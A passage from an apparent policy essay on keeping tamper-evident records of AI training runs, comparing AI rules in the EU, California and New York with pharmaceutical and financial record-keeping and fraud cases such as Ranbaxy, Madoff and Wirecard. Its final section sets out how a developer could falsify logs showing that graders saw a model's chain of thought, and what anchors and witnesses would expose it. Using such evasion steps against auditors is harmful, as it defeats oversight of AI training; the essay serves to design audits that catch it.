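None of the three accounts mentions questions about graders, reward signals or how companies keep their training logs. The questions about outside evaluators may eventually lead to questions about training logs, since an evaluator who finds logs missing can tell the AI Office.

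Sources disagree about what happens when a provider ignores a Commission request for information. According to Mondaq, the provider risks a fine under Article 101. Euractiv reports that the Commission would first send a further request, and could fine the provider only if it ignored that too. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, no one has to answer a simple request about an AI system, although a misleading reply can still bring a fine. For AI models, Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply" the information, which seems to make a reply mandatory.

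The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. An engineer who had saved a tree head from an internal log could use the tool to report that the company had shown the regulator a different tree head.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

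Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. This is the law's only retention rule, so they have no duty to keep configurations, grader inputs or checkpoints. The law also doesn't require them to protect any record from alteration. Publication partly makes up for this, because anyone can save a copy of the framework and notice a later change. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

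SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the developer's compliance with its own framework. A developer might, for example, promise in its framework that graders will not see the chain of thought, then wrongly announce that it has kept the promise. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the developer could argue that it knew of no exposure. A company with few records will find that easier to argue than one whose logs show the exposure, unless a court decides that making the claim without checking was unreasonable. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

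The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring training evidence. It would have required large developers to record the specific tests used in their safety assessments, and the results, as and when reasonably possible and in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The records would have been contemporaneous, but they would have covered testing rather than training. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature amended the Act in 2026 and adopted wording close to California's. The duty to record tests does not appear to have survived.

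The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the June 2025 version.

The table compares the two state laws with the European rules. The last column gives the maximum.

| Rule | Retention period | Integrity requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | None for the provider; ten years for the representative of a non-EU provider | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
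| AI Act, high-risk systems | Ten years for documentation; six months or more for logs of use | None specific to records | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Code of Practice | Ten years for model documentation and its earlier versions; five years for incident records | Protection from "unintended alterations" | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply |
| California, SB 53 | Five years, for the full text of redacted documents | None | $1 million per violation |
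| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Apparently the same as California | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

These rules are much less detailed than those for drug manufacturers, who must record each production step as it happens, or brokers, whose regulators specify how electronic records must be stored.

### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An audit duty does not by itself determine how long developers must keep training logs, or in what form, but it can give them a practical reason to keep them. If an auditor arrives in January 2029 to examine the previous year and the developer deletes grader inputs after 90 days, the auditor will see inputs only from October 2028 onwards. The auditor can ask in advance for a longer retention period, and could also receive a signed tree head every month to detect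 later changes to the logs. The strength of the developer's incentive will depend largely on whether an auditor may report missing records as a failure in itself.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these sets a retention period or a rule about the integrity of records. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. A company's own auditor could still ask for training logs when checking its internal controls, but would have to ask early, because promising an audit does not stop a company from deleting its logs before the first one.

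## Pharmaceutical batch records as a comparison

AI laws mostly require a developer to describe how it trains its models, whereas a drug manufacturer must document how it made each batch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send inspectors to compare that document with the factory. The main rules are in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), published in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations.

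Process records matter in drug manufacturing because testing a tablet destroys it, so a manufacturer can test only a few from each batch. US law therefore treats a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if every tested tablet passes. Claims about the graders used in AI training are similar because they also concern the process.

### From the recipe to the release

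Suppose a company makes 500-milligram tablets in batches of 200,000, so each batch needs 100 kilograms of active ingredient. The company first writes a master production record, the approved recipe for that product and batch size. One person signs and dates it by hand, and a second person independently checks, signs and dates it. The record contains the weight of every component, the full instructions and the theoretical yield, with limits beyond which the company must investigate. The quality control unit, which has the authority to reject batches, must approve any change to the written procedures.

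For each batch, staff start from a checked and signed copy of the master record. Under section 211.188 they then document every significant step, including:

- the date, and the machine or production line
- the specific lot of each ingredient, and the weight used
- test results during production
- the actual yield, as a quantity and as a percentage of the theoretical yield
- the people who performed the step and those who directly supervised or checked it

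Staff must make these entries "at the time of performance", and must record and justify any departure from the procedure.

When one worker weighs out an ingredient, a second checks that the quality unit has released it, that the weight matches the batch record and that the container has the right label. One person then adds the ingredient and another verifies the addition. If a machine does the work, the rules require only one person, who checks that the machine did it properly. The rule for machines suits training runs, which are almost entirely automated. The equivalent check would be for someone to read some of the text that the graders actually received, as Redwood Research proposed after Anthropic's error.

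The yield calculation tests whether the record is complete. If the batch produces 191,000 tablets, the yield is 95.5%, and a company with a lower limit of 97% has to find out what happened to the missing tablets. Staff normally have to reconcile labels too, comparing the number issued with the numbers used and returned. The earlier comparison of stored episodes with training steps is the same kind of check, and an archive that covers 46,000 of 50,000 steps has a yield of 92%.

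Each major machine also has its own log, which lists the date, time, product and lot number of each batch in chronological order. An inspector who finds a lot number in a machine's log but no matching batch record knows that a record is missing. For a training run, the equivalent is the job scheduler's log, which shows what ran on each group of chips and when.

Before the company can release a batch, its quality unit must review all of the batch's production records. The unit must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already shipped, and extend the investigation to other batches that the problem may have affected.

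Section 211.180 requires the company to keep batch records for at least one year after the batch's expiry date. Throughout that time, the records must be readily available at the site to inspectors, who may copy them. A model has no expiry date, so a developer would have to count the retention period from the day it withdraws the model from use.

### The ALCOA standard

The FDA expects these records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which it abbreviates as ALCOA. An attributable entry identifies the person or machine that made it. A legible entry stays readable for the whole retention period. A contemporaneous entry is made when the event happens, an original entry is the first recording or a verified true copy, and an accurate entry matches what happened.

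An engineer's September summary of the March grader settings could be attributable, legible and accurate, but it would not be contemporaneous or original. Later versions of the ALCOA standard add qualities such as completeness and traceability. According to GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*, the European Union's draft documentation chapter defines the longest version, ALCOA++, in a new glossary.

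### Electronic audit trails

When manufacturers moved from paper to computers, the FDA added rules known as Part 11. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Each signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The software must link signatures to records so that nobody can transfer a signature to a false record "by ordinary means".

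Those last words do not rule out changes by an administrator with unusual access. Part 11 also allows closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records control access to the computer. It calls for additional measures, such as encryption and digital signatures, only where outsiders control access. A company can therefore comply with Part 11 without giving any hash to an outsider, and its audit trail can be an ordinary database history that the company could rewrite. The same body of drug regulations requires tamper-evident packaging for most over-the-counter medicines, so that buyers can see whether somebody has opened the box, but it gives outsiders no comparable way to check batch records.

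The FDA also doesn't enforce all of Part 11. It uses its discretion over certain provisions on audit trails, system validation, retention and copying, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a guide from a software consultancy. The underlying duties, such as keeping batch records, still apply in full.

The European counterpart, Annex 11, dates from 2011 and is weaker on this point. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* compares it with a proposed replacement:

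| Subject | Annex 11 (2011) | Draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system needs an audit trail | The company should consider one, based on risk | Mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data |
| Reason for a change | Staff should document it | The system must ask for a reason and record it |
| Switching the trail off | Not covered in the comparison | The trail stays locked on, and the system logs any attempt to edit or disable it |

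The draft of Annex 11 appeared on 7 July 2025 and was open for comment until 7 October, according to *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4* (2025). It came with drafts of Chapter 4, on documentation, and a new Annex 22, on the use of AI in making medicines. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes all three as one framework.

The final text is late. The European Medicines Agency aimed, in its plan for 2025 to 2027, to send the documentation chapter and Annex 11 to the Commission in parallel in the first quarter of 2026. The agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) moved both to the fourth quarter. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revisions as in progress, so inspectors still apply the 2011 version.

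Regulation of veterinary medicines is ahead of that of human medicines. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* (2026) reports that manufacturers of veterinary medicines have had directly binding rules since 16 July 2026, including an annex on computerised systems and data integrity.

### Reserve samples

Section 211.170 requires manufacturers to keep a representative reserve sample of each lot of the finished drug and of each lot in every shipment of an active ingredient. They must store the finished-drug sample in the container in which they sell the drug or in one with essentially the same characteristics. Each sample must contain at least twice the quantity needed for all the required tests, except those for sterility and pyrogens (substances that cause fever). In most cases, manufacturers must keep the samples until one year after the drug's expiry date.

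A reserve sample lets a laboratory check the drug without relying on the batch record. Suppose the record shows that every tablet contains about 500 milligrams of active ingredient. If the laboratory dissolves 20 tablets from the reserve sample and finds an average of 430 milligrams, either the record is wrong or the drug has deteriorated.

A retained checkpoint is a training run's closest equivalent to a reserve sample. It is better in some ways, because an auditor can test it repeatedly without using it up, and it does not deteriorate if the storage is sound. If the developer gave an outsider the checkpoint's hash when it was saved, the auditor can also rule out a later substitution. A drug inspector cannot verify a reserve bottle of tablets this way, but can compare it with tablets from the same lot bought at a pharmacy. An auditor cannot make a similar comparison for intermediate checkpoints,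 because the developer never releases them.

Drug batches and trained models differ mainly in what a test of the finished product can show. A laboratory can directly measure the amount of active ingredient in a tablet, but whether a grader read the model's reasoning is a fact about what happened during training, and no known test of the weights can reliably recover it. Sterility is a closer comparison. If one vial in a thousand is contaminated, a test of 20 vials finds contamination only about 2% of the time, so manufacturers of sterile drugs have to rely heavily on controlling and recording the process.

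A lot is also supposed to be uniform, so a few tablets can represent the rest, whereas a checkpoint represents only one moment in a run. For the claim about graders, the better equivalent of a reserve sample is the text each grader received and a copy of the grader's weights. An auditor needs both for the re-grading described earlier. The weights correspond to the sample of the active ingredient, which the manufacturer keeps separately from the finished tablets.

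A hash alone cannot replace a reserve sample, because an auditor cannot test a deleted checkpoint using only its hash. The hash is more like a photograph of a drug's package. Mondaq notes that the EU now lets some companies that repackage veterinary medicines keep photographs instead of physical samples, with the regulator's prior approval. A photograph can show what the package looked like, but nobody can use it to measure the drug inside.

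### Failing results that became passing ones

In 2005, FDA inspectors reported that analysts and supervisors at Able Laboratories, a generic drug manufacturer in New Jersey, had replaced failing test results with passing ones. Many of the tests used chromatography, in which an instrument separates a mixture and draws a curve whose peaks show how much of each substance is present. Staff had cut and pasted these curves, swapped sample vials, changed the recorded weights of samples and altered how the software processed the data.

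Changing the recorded weight of a sample can turn a failing result into a passing one. Suppose a 100-milligram sample contains 88 milligrams of the expected substance. Its result is 88%, which fails a 90% minimum. If the analyst enters the sample weight as 97 milligrams, the result becomes 90.7% and the batch passes.

Electronic data still held in the laboratory's software did not match the paper records, which exposed the substitutions. Able's quality unit had not reviewed the electronic data or the audit trails before releasing batches. Earlier FDA inspections had missed the practice, probably because inspectors at the time worked mainly from printouts. Able stopped production, recalled its entire product line and filed for bankruptcy within months. Four former employees pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2007.

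The audit trail in this case contained useful evidence, but nobody had read it. The second-person check also failed because supervisors took part in the falsification. Two signatures from the same department protect against mistakes and against one dishonest employee, but much less so when both signers want to get the batch out.

### Tests on the wrong dates

The American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in fines, forfeiture and civil settlements. Part of the case concerned stability tests, which determine a drug's shelf life. In these tests, a manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at fixed intervals, such as every three months.

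Ranbaxy admitted that it had given the FDA false dates for some of these tests. It had run them weeks or months after the reported dates, and had run some on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart. It had also kept samples awaiting testing in a refrigerator for unknown periods without telling the FDA. Most drugs break down more slowly in the cold, so these samples might have looked more stable than the tablets in a patient's cupboard.

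The investigation began after Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy manager who had compiled evidence of false data, contacted the FDA in 2005. Inspectors visited the company's plant at Paonta Sahib the following year. The US Justice Department's public summary of the plea relies on the difference between reported and actual test dates and does not mention an audit trail. An audit trail inside the laboratory software would have helped only if inspectors had compared its timestamps with the dates in Ranbaxy's reports.

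Outside anchors could have made the false dates much harder to produce. If Ranbaxy had needed to send a hash of each result to an outside party on the day of the test, it could not have run the three-month and six-month tests together and dated them separately. It would have had to invent the three-month result in advance and hope that the later measurements agreed. The log still would not have shown that samples were kept in a refrigerator, since a correctly dated result can come from a wrongly stored sample.

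A developer could falsify safety evaluations in the same way by claiming to have tested the model at three stages of a run when it had tested all three checkpoints in one afternoon at the end. Same-day anchors would expose the false dates here too.

### Torn records in the rubbish

In a July 2023 warning letter, the FDA described the destruction of records at the drug company Intas's plant in Sanand, India. Inspectors who visited in late 2022 had found plastic bags full of shredded and torn documents, and learned that an analyst had poured acid over a bin that held balance slips. These slips are small printouts of sample weights, and reviewers need them to detect changes like those Able's analysts made.

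Press accounts describe the visit as unannounced, which probably mattered because staff with a few weeks' notice could have emptied the bins. Electronic audit trails offered limited protection because a trail covers only the system that produces it. If a balance prints its reading on paper without sending it to a computer, the paper is the only original. Similarly, a training log would contain nothing about a grader prompt that a researcher tested on a private machine and then pasted into the run.

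Closing a plant can also harm patients. Intas made a large share of the cisplatin used in the United States, and its suspension of production contributed to a shortage of that cancer drug in 2023.

### From batch record to training run

The table follows a batch from the recipe to the inspection. The last column is a judgement about how easily a frontier developer could adopt each practice.

| Step | Drug manufacturer | Frontier developer | Difficulty |
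|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the recipe | Two people sign the master record | Two people sign the resolved configuration, including the graders' inputs, and an outside party gets the hash | Minutes per version |
| 2. Start the batch | Staff work from a checked copy | The launcher accepts only an approved configuration and logs any override as a deviation | Some engineering |
| 3. Check the ingredients | Staff identify and test each lot | Software hashes the data, task environments and grader weights on arrival | Cheap |
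| 4. Record each step | Staff write entries as they work | Software logs every checkpoint, restart and change of settings | Cheap |
| 5. Second-person check | Another worker verifies weights and additions | A colleague reads a sample of real grader inputs at the start and after each change | A few hours each time |
| 6. Reconcile quantities | Staff compare yield with theory | Software compares stored episodes with training steps | Cheap |
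| 7. Log the machines | Each major machine has its own log | The scheduler logs every job on the cluster | Cheap to keep, hard for an outsider to trust |
| 8. Review before release | The quality unit can reject the batch | A separate team reads the records and can block the release | Needs real authority |
| 9. Keep records and samples | One year after expiry | Grader inputs and sampled checkpoints until a year after withdrawal | Moderate storage cost |
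| 10. Inspect | FDA inspectors may arrive without notice | No settled equivalent | Needs a legal power or a contract |

The first six steps take little work because the software that runs training can write the entries itself. A developer that had adopted them would probably have caught the larger of Anthropic's grader errors sooner.

Steps 7 to 9 depend more on inspection. A scheduler log shows an undeclared run only if the developer has not removed the entry, and a quality team that reports to the head of research is under the same pressure as Able's. Inspectors keep such records accurate by looking at things the company did not prepare for them, such as a refrigerator or a rubbish bag. In the United States they can enter a factory at any reasonable time, and a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacturer refuses to let them in. Foreign plants usually had weeks of notice, but in May 2025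 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced visits abroad. The agency said it already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign plants as at domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had been warned.

An unannounced inspection of a training cluster would differ from one of a drug laboratory because engineers can delete files faster than laboratory staff can dispose of physical evidence. The inspector would ask to see the list of running jobs at once and compare it with the declared runs. The inspector would then pick a job, have the program write out the next hundred grader inputs, and check that their hashes appear in the log. The inspector would also copy the current checkpoint on the spot, as a reserve sample that the developer had not selected. Random daily draws, like those described earlier for checkpoints, achieve part of this without a visit, because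 the developer cannot know in advance which hour's records it will have to show.

Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI come closest to this so far, but OpenAI knows when the assessors are there.

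## Financial audit trails as a comparison

A drug company can invent a tablet test by falsifying only its own files, but a real trade leaves records at several firms. When a broker buys 1,000 shares for a client, the seller's broker, the exchange and the clearing house that settles the trade each record it for their own purposes. To invent a trade, a broker would have to get false entries into all their books. American regulators rely on this duplication and also set detailed rules for how firms store their own records.

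### What brokers have to keep

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, applies to broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for clients or themselves. They must keep their blotters (daily lists of trades) for six years and most business correspondence for three. In 1997 the SEC allowed them to store records on optical disks, provided that the disks could be written only once (SEC, 1997).

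The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) now also lets firms use a system that permits changes, as long as an audit trail records every modification and deletion, when it happened and who was responsible, if anyone. The firm must be able to re-create the original from this trail. According to FINRA (2022), the brokers' self-regulatory body, firms no longer have to assure their examiners that the system meets the conditions.

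The SEC made the change because write-once archives had become expensive copies that were rarely used. Firms worked in their ordinary databases, and examiners usually asked for data from those too, because they were easier to search. Examiners requested the write-once copy only when they suspected alteration. If a developer kept an editable experiment tracker and a write-once archive, the archive would probably be rarely used as well, so auditors should compare a random sample of records from the two even when they don't suspect alteration.

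Trade associations had asked for a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted to be able to test whether a firm can produce a changed or deleted record in its original form. The European Code of Practice, which asks AI developers to control their documentation for quality and integrity, is closer to the version the SEC rejected. Under a rule like the SEC's, a regulator could have an engineer change a test entry in the graders' settings and then ask the developer to retrieve the original.

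The audit trail only has to cover final records. A broker's system updates its list of trades all day, but the requirement applies to the finished daily blotter. If a similar rule for AI treated the training configuration at midnight as the final record, the audit trail would not show an override that let graders see the model's reasoning from 2 to 5 p.m.

Since the 2022 amendments, an executive of the firm can also be the one who promises to help regulators obtain its records. Previously, a third party with its own access to the records had to make that promise. Like the FDA's Part 11, the rule does not require firms to give outsiders a hash of their records.

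Under the rule, a cloud company that files the new form of undertaking with the SEC must promise not to obstruct regulators and, if the broker fails, to help a court-appointed trustee reach the records.

### What auditors have to keep

In late 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about their client Enron, an energy company then close to collapse. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* cites section 103 of the Act as the source of the duty to keep audit papers for at least seven years.

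The PCAOB's current standard for audit documentation is *AS 1215*. The documentation must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did, who did it, who reviewed it and when. It must include evidence that contradicts the team's conclusions. After the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason.

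An audit team now has 14 days after releasing its report to close the audit file, down from 45. The shorter deadline applied first to large firms, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to all other firms a year later. One purpose was to reduce the opportunity to alter papers improperly, Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*.

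AS 1215 also covers work that is missing from the file. If it later appears that the team may have skipped a procedure, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that the team performed it, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. By that standard, an engineer who remembers in October that the graders never saw the reasoning could help explain a written record but could not replace one.

A developer could close its training file 14 days after releasing a model and give an outsider the file's hash. In the example 90-day run, that would leave the first day's entries open to editing for at least 104 days. The deadline would suit documents people write, such as approvals and summaries, but software-generated entries need the hourly or daily anchors described earlier.

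### Destroying or falsifying a record

Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime for any person or company, including an AI developer, to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The crime, under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, carries up to 20 years in prison. The section applies even if the agency has not yet opened the investigation, as long as the person has it in mind. Auditors who wilfully break the retention rules face up to ten years under a separate section.

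A developer that deletes grader inputs after 90 days under a routine schedule does not violate section 1519. If a manager orders the same deletion because an agency might ask for the inputs, it could be a crime. Backfilling entries to mislead an agency could be one too, since the section also covers false entries. Prosecutors have to prove intent, and an outside anchor could help them by showing that somebody added an entry dated March after the agency's letter arrived.

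### Records in other people's books

An auditor can verify a company's cash without relying on its ledger, using a method called confirmation. With the company's permission, the auditor writes to the bank at an independently found address, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. If the ledger shows €10 million on 31 December and the bank reports €2 million, the auditor has found the problem without understanding how anyone altered the ledger. The method depends on the company never handling the letter or the reply.

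American regulators have automated a similar comparison for share trading across the whole market. The Consolidated Audit Trail collects reports from brokers and exchanges on each order's origin, routing, changes, cancellation and execution. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how software links these reports in a "daisy chain" of order identifiers.

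Suppose a broker receives an order for 500 shares and sends it to an exchange at 10:02. The broker reports sending the order, and the exchange reports receiving it, under the same identifier. If the broker omits its report, the exchange's report has no match. If the broker claims to have sent the order at 10:05, the records show it arriving three minutes before the broker sent it.

The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012, and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024. It took in 154 trillion events that year, about ten times the original forecast. Its 2025 budget was $248 million, compared with a 2016 estimate of about $56 million. Dividing that budget by the 2024 volume gives roughly $1.60 per million events, and at that rate a training log of 100 million entries would cost $160. The system no longer holds customers' names, so regulators have to request them from brokers.

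On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the system from the exchanges and from FINRA. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data as now. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the proposal would extend some rules on synchronising clocks to the exchanges and would require firms to keep their own records of the reported data for at least three years. Investigators can put events from two systems in order only if the systems' clocks agree. METR had trouble with this at OpenAI, where the agents' transcripts had only approximate times.

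### Madoff

Bernard Madoff's New York firm told its investment clients that it bought shares in large American companies and limited the risk with options. It made practically none of these trades. Employees looked up past prices, chose trades that would have produced the promised return, and used a computer to print matching statements and trade confirmations. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion, almost all of it fictitious.

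Two programmers at Bernard Madoff's firm, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote software that produced false historical records for examiners and outside accountants. A jury convicted them and three colleagues in 2014. Frank DiPascali, who ran the scheme from day to day, testified that staff had cooled a freshly printed ledger in a refrigerator and thrown it around the office to make it look used before giving it to auditors.

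The SEC examined or investigated Bernard Madoff's firm several times, but the agency's inspector general found in 2009 that the staff had never checked the trades with an independent party. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares in electronic form, and expected to be caught within days. Nobody compared the depository's records with his. According to the inspector general, one client's statement in early 2005 showed about $2.5 billion of shares in large companies, when Madoff's depository account held less than $18 million of them. Clients had no independent custodian to ask because the firm held their assets itself, and its auditor had only one active accountant. The fraud ended only when clients asked for more money than the firm had.

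SEC Rule 17a-4 required Madoff's firm to keep electronic records in write-once storage. This could not have stopped the false monthly statements, because staff invented the trades first and would have stored the statements on time. It could have exposed a ledger that staff created years later for an examiner, because no copy would have been stored on the right date. But the examiner would have had to ask for the write-once original, which SEC staff seldom did.

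The Consolidated Audit Trail would make a fraud like Madoff's harder today, since regulators could search it for the claimed orders without contacting the firm. Madoff sometimes claimed to trade through counterparties in Europe, which might have explained a missing order. The depository's records would still have shown that he did not hold the American shares he claimed to keep there.

### KPMG

The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year, and the firm is not supposed to know in advance which ones. From 2015, staff at KPMG's American arm obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections. Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019) explains that the information came from PCAOB staff who wanted jobs at KPMG, and that KPMG altered its audit papers to avoid findings of deficient work.

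The 2016 list reached KPMG in late March, after the firm had issued its reports on the 2015 accounts. For a report issued on 25 February, the 45-day deadline for closing the file was 10 April. Reviewers went back through the selected audits, improved the papers and in some cases did work that the team should have done before signing. Under a 14-day deadline, the same file would have had to be closed by 10 March, before the list arrived.

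The surprise inspection failed as a check. The inspectors had no earlier version of the papers to compare, and a file closed within the deadline looks normal. If KPMG had sent the PCAOB a hash of each file on the day it issued the report, it would have had much less room to alter the papers unnoticed. A mismatch alone would have been weak evidence of tampering, because auditors may legitimately tidy a file before it closes, but inspectors could have asked for the original version and compared the two. The scheme came to light in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received an early warning of an inspection reported it within the firm.

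Write-once storage would have helped only if it had captured the file on the day of the report. If staff had locked the file at the 45-day deadline, the lock would have protected the altered version. (Rule 17a-4 does not apply to audit papers, so KPMG had no duty under it.)

The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that some KPMG staff also cheated in internal exams. Accounting Today describes how the link to each exam contained the pass mark, which staff edited before they opened the test. Some passed with fewer than 25% of answers right. Their "passed" records were false from the start, so write-once storage would have preserved the false results. Editing the link closely resembles overriding a training configuration from the command line. A server that logged each incoming link in full would have recorded the altered pass marks. The Irish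 Times' *KPMG to pay $50m fine for using stolen watchdog data* reports that KPMG admitted wrongdoing in the settlement.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported large profits from business through partners in Asia. It said that the proceeds, eventually €1.9 billion or about a quarter of its balance sheet, were in bank accounts that a trustee managed for it. Its auditor, EY, approved the accounts for years. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm that it did.

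Wirecard then said the money was at two banks in the Philippines. When EY asked them to confirm this in June 2020, both replied that the account documents were forgeries and that Wirecard was not a customer. The country's central bank said the money had never entered the Philippine financial system. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after it announced that the €1.9 billion was missing.

Once somebody asked the banks directly, their own ledgers exposed the fraud almost immediately. EY's confirmation procedure had failed because the replies came through people with an interest in the answer. Write-once storage would not have prevented the fraud, because a forged letter can be stored as easily as a genuine one, but a locked copy could have helped prosecutors show who had supplied which document and when. Under a stricter rule for financial years ending from mid-June 2025, American auditors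 must either confirm cash with whoever holds it or obtain evidence directly from an outside source.

### Whose books would show a training run

A training run has no counterparty in the way a trade does. The developer writes the code, owns or rents the chips, runs the graders and keeps the results. However, several outsiders keep records of parts of the run for billing or for their own protection.

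| Outside party | What its records could test | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that rents out the chips | Dates and size of runs, including undeclared ones | What the chips computed, and any run on the developer's own chips |
| Electricity supplier | Whether a data centre was busy at the stated time | Which job used the power |
| Supplier of data or task environments | Versions and delivery dates in the data manifest | How the developer used them |
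| Outside evaluator with an early model | That a certain version existed on a certain date | How the developer had trained it |
| Separate company that runs the graders | What each grader received | Anything the developer graded itself |

Electricity records are an imprecise check on training activity. A cluster of 100,000 chips that draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, uses about 302,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. A hidden run on a tenth of those chips for 30 days would use about 10,000 megawatt-hours, or 3% of that total. If the site also serves customers, normal changes in their demand could easily hide a difference that small. Meter readings could still help show that a claim was false if it placed training in a month when the building was nearly idle.

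An auditor could check a cloud company's records much as it would check a bank balance, by writing to the company directly. A usage report forwarded by the developer deserves no more trust than Wirecard's bank letters. But the cloud company knows only how many chips ran and for how long, so its answer could reveal a missing run but would not help verify the claim about graders.

For that claim, the best outside record would come from a separate company that stood between the training program and the graders. It could run the graders itself, or only a small relay that passes each input on and keeps a hash of it. If an average episode has 10,000 tokens, ten trillion tokens make a billion episodes, and their hashes would take up 32 gigabytes. An auditor could then hash the developer's stored inputs and compare the results with the company's list. The hashes would not match if the developer had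 removed the reasoning from its stored inputs. The comparison would also reveal missing inputs, and the auditor could search the rest for reasoning.

No frontier developer is known to use such a relay. It would slightly delay every graded episode and, unless the operator sealed it, would expose some of the developer's most valuable training material to an outsider. An engineer could also bypass the relay for some episodes, so the auditor would have to compare the number of inputs that passed through it with the number of scores the training program used.

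It would be safer for the auditor or a regulator to appoint the relay's operator than for the developer to do so. A developer that owned the relay company would be in the same position as Madoff's firm, which acted as its own custodian. A separate company that the developer selected and paid could become as unreliable as Wirecard's trustee.

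## Where a training record can still be fabricated afterwards

A training run has no counterparty that keeps its own account, so an auditor works mostly from the developer's records. How hard those records are to falsify depends on how the developer kept them from the start. Suppose a developer runs reinforcement learning for 90 days, with a billion graded episodes. For ten days in month two, a command-line override lets the graders read the model's chain of thought in 80 million episodes (8%). The developer releases the model in month four. In month nine, an auditor asks whether graders ever saw the reasoning. The developer has discovered the exposure by then but decides to answer no.

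### What the false answer would take

If the developer keeps only written documentation, it may not have to falsify any of it. The design document from before the run lists the task and the final answer as the graders' inputs, because that was the plan. One employee can copy that sentence into the reply in an hour at most. An outside representative with an old copy of the document cannot contradict the reply, because the old copy contains the same sentence. Disproving the reply would take a surviving chat message or a colleague who remembers the override.

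Suppose instead that staff can edit both the developer's experiment tracker and its archive of episodes. To falsify the record, someone has to change the setting in the tracker and cut the reasoning out of 80 million stored grader inputs. At 10,000 tokens per episode and four bytes per token, that is about 3.2 terabytes of text, which a short program could process overnight. One engineer with the right permissions could do it, or two if a separate administrator controls the database's edit history. The auditor could still catch them by rerunning the graders on the stored inputs, because some of the new scores would not match the recorded ones. To prevent this, the engineers would have to re-grade the altered inputs and overwrite the old scores. At an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost up to $400,000, far more than the rest of the work.

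If a hash chain never leaves the company, a forger only has the extra work of recomputing it, which takes minutes, or a night if every entry is signed. In the library that Ojewale and colleagues published, the first entry of every log links to the same fixed word, "GENESIS", so a chain that an engineer builds in month nine starts exactly like one from month one. The chain does help against an employee acting alone. If the security team holds the signing key, someone from that team has to take part too.

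With daily anchors, an outside witness holds the tree head for every day since the exposure, about 210 of them by month nine. To change the old entries, the developer would need the witness to countersign a second history and give up its copies of the first. Anyone else who had saved a tree head would have to give it up too. If the auditor requires signatures from four of five witnesses, at least three would have to sign both histories, and any of them could report the approach. No engineer could arrange this alone, and the main deterrent would be the risk of being caught.

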